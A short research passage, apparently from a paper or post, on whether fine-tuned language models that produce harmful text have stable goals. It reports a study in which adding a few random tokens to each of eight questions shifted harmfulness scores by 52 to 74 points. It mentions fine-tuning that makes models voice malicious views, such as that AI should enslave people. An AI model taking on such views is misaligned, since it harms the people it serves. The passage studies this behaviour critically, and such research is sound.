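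It is unclear whether these models have goals. Before fine-tuning, a model could already predict what a malicious author would write, and fine-tuning made it produce such text more often without being asked. The tests mostly score single answers, so they give little evidence about whether a model that says AI should enslave people would work towards it. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of eight questions, which left the meaning essentially unchanged. The harmfulness of the answers to a given question varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. If a model had a stable goal, its answers should not depend so heavily on a few random tokens.
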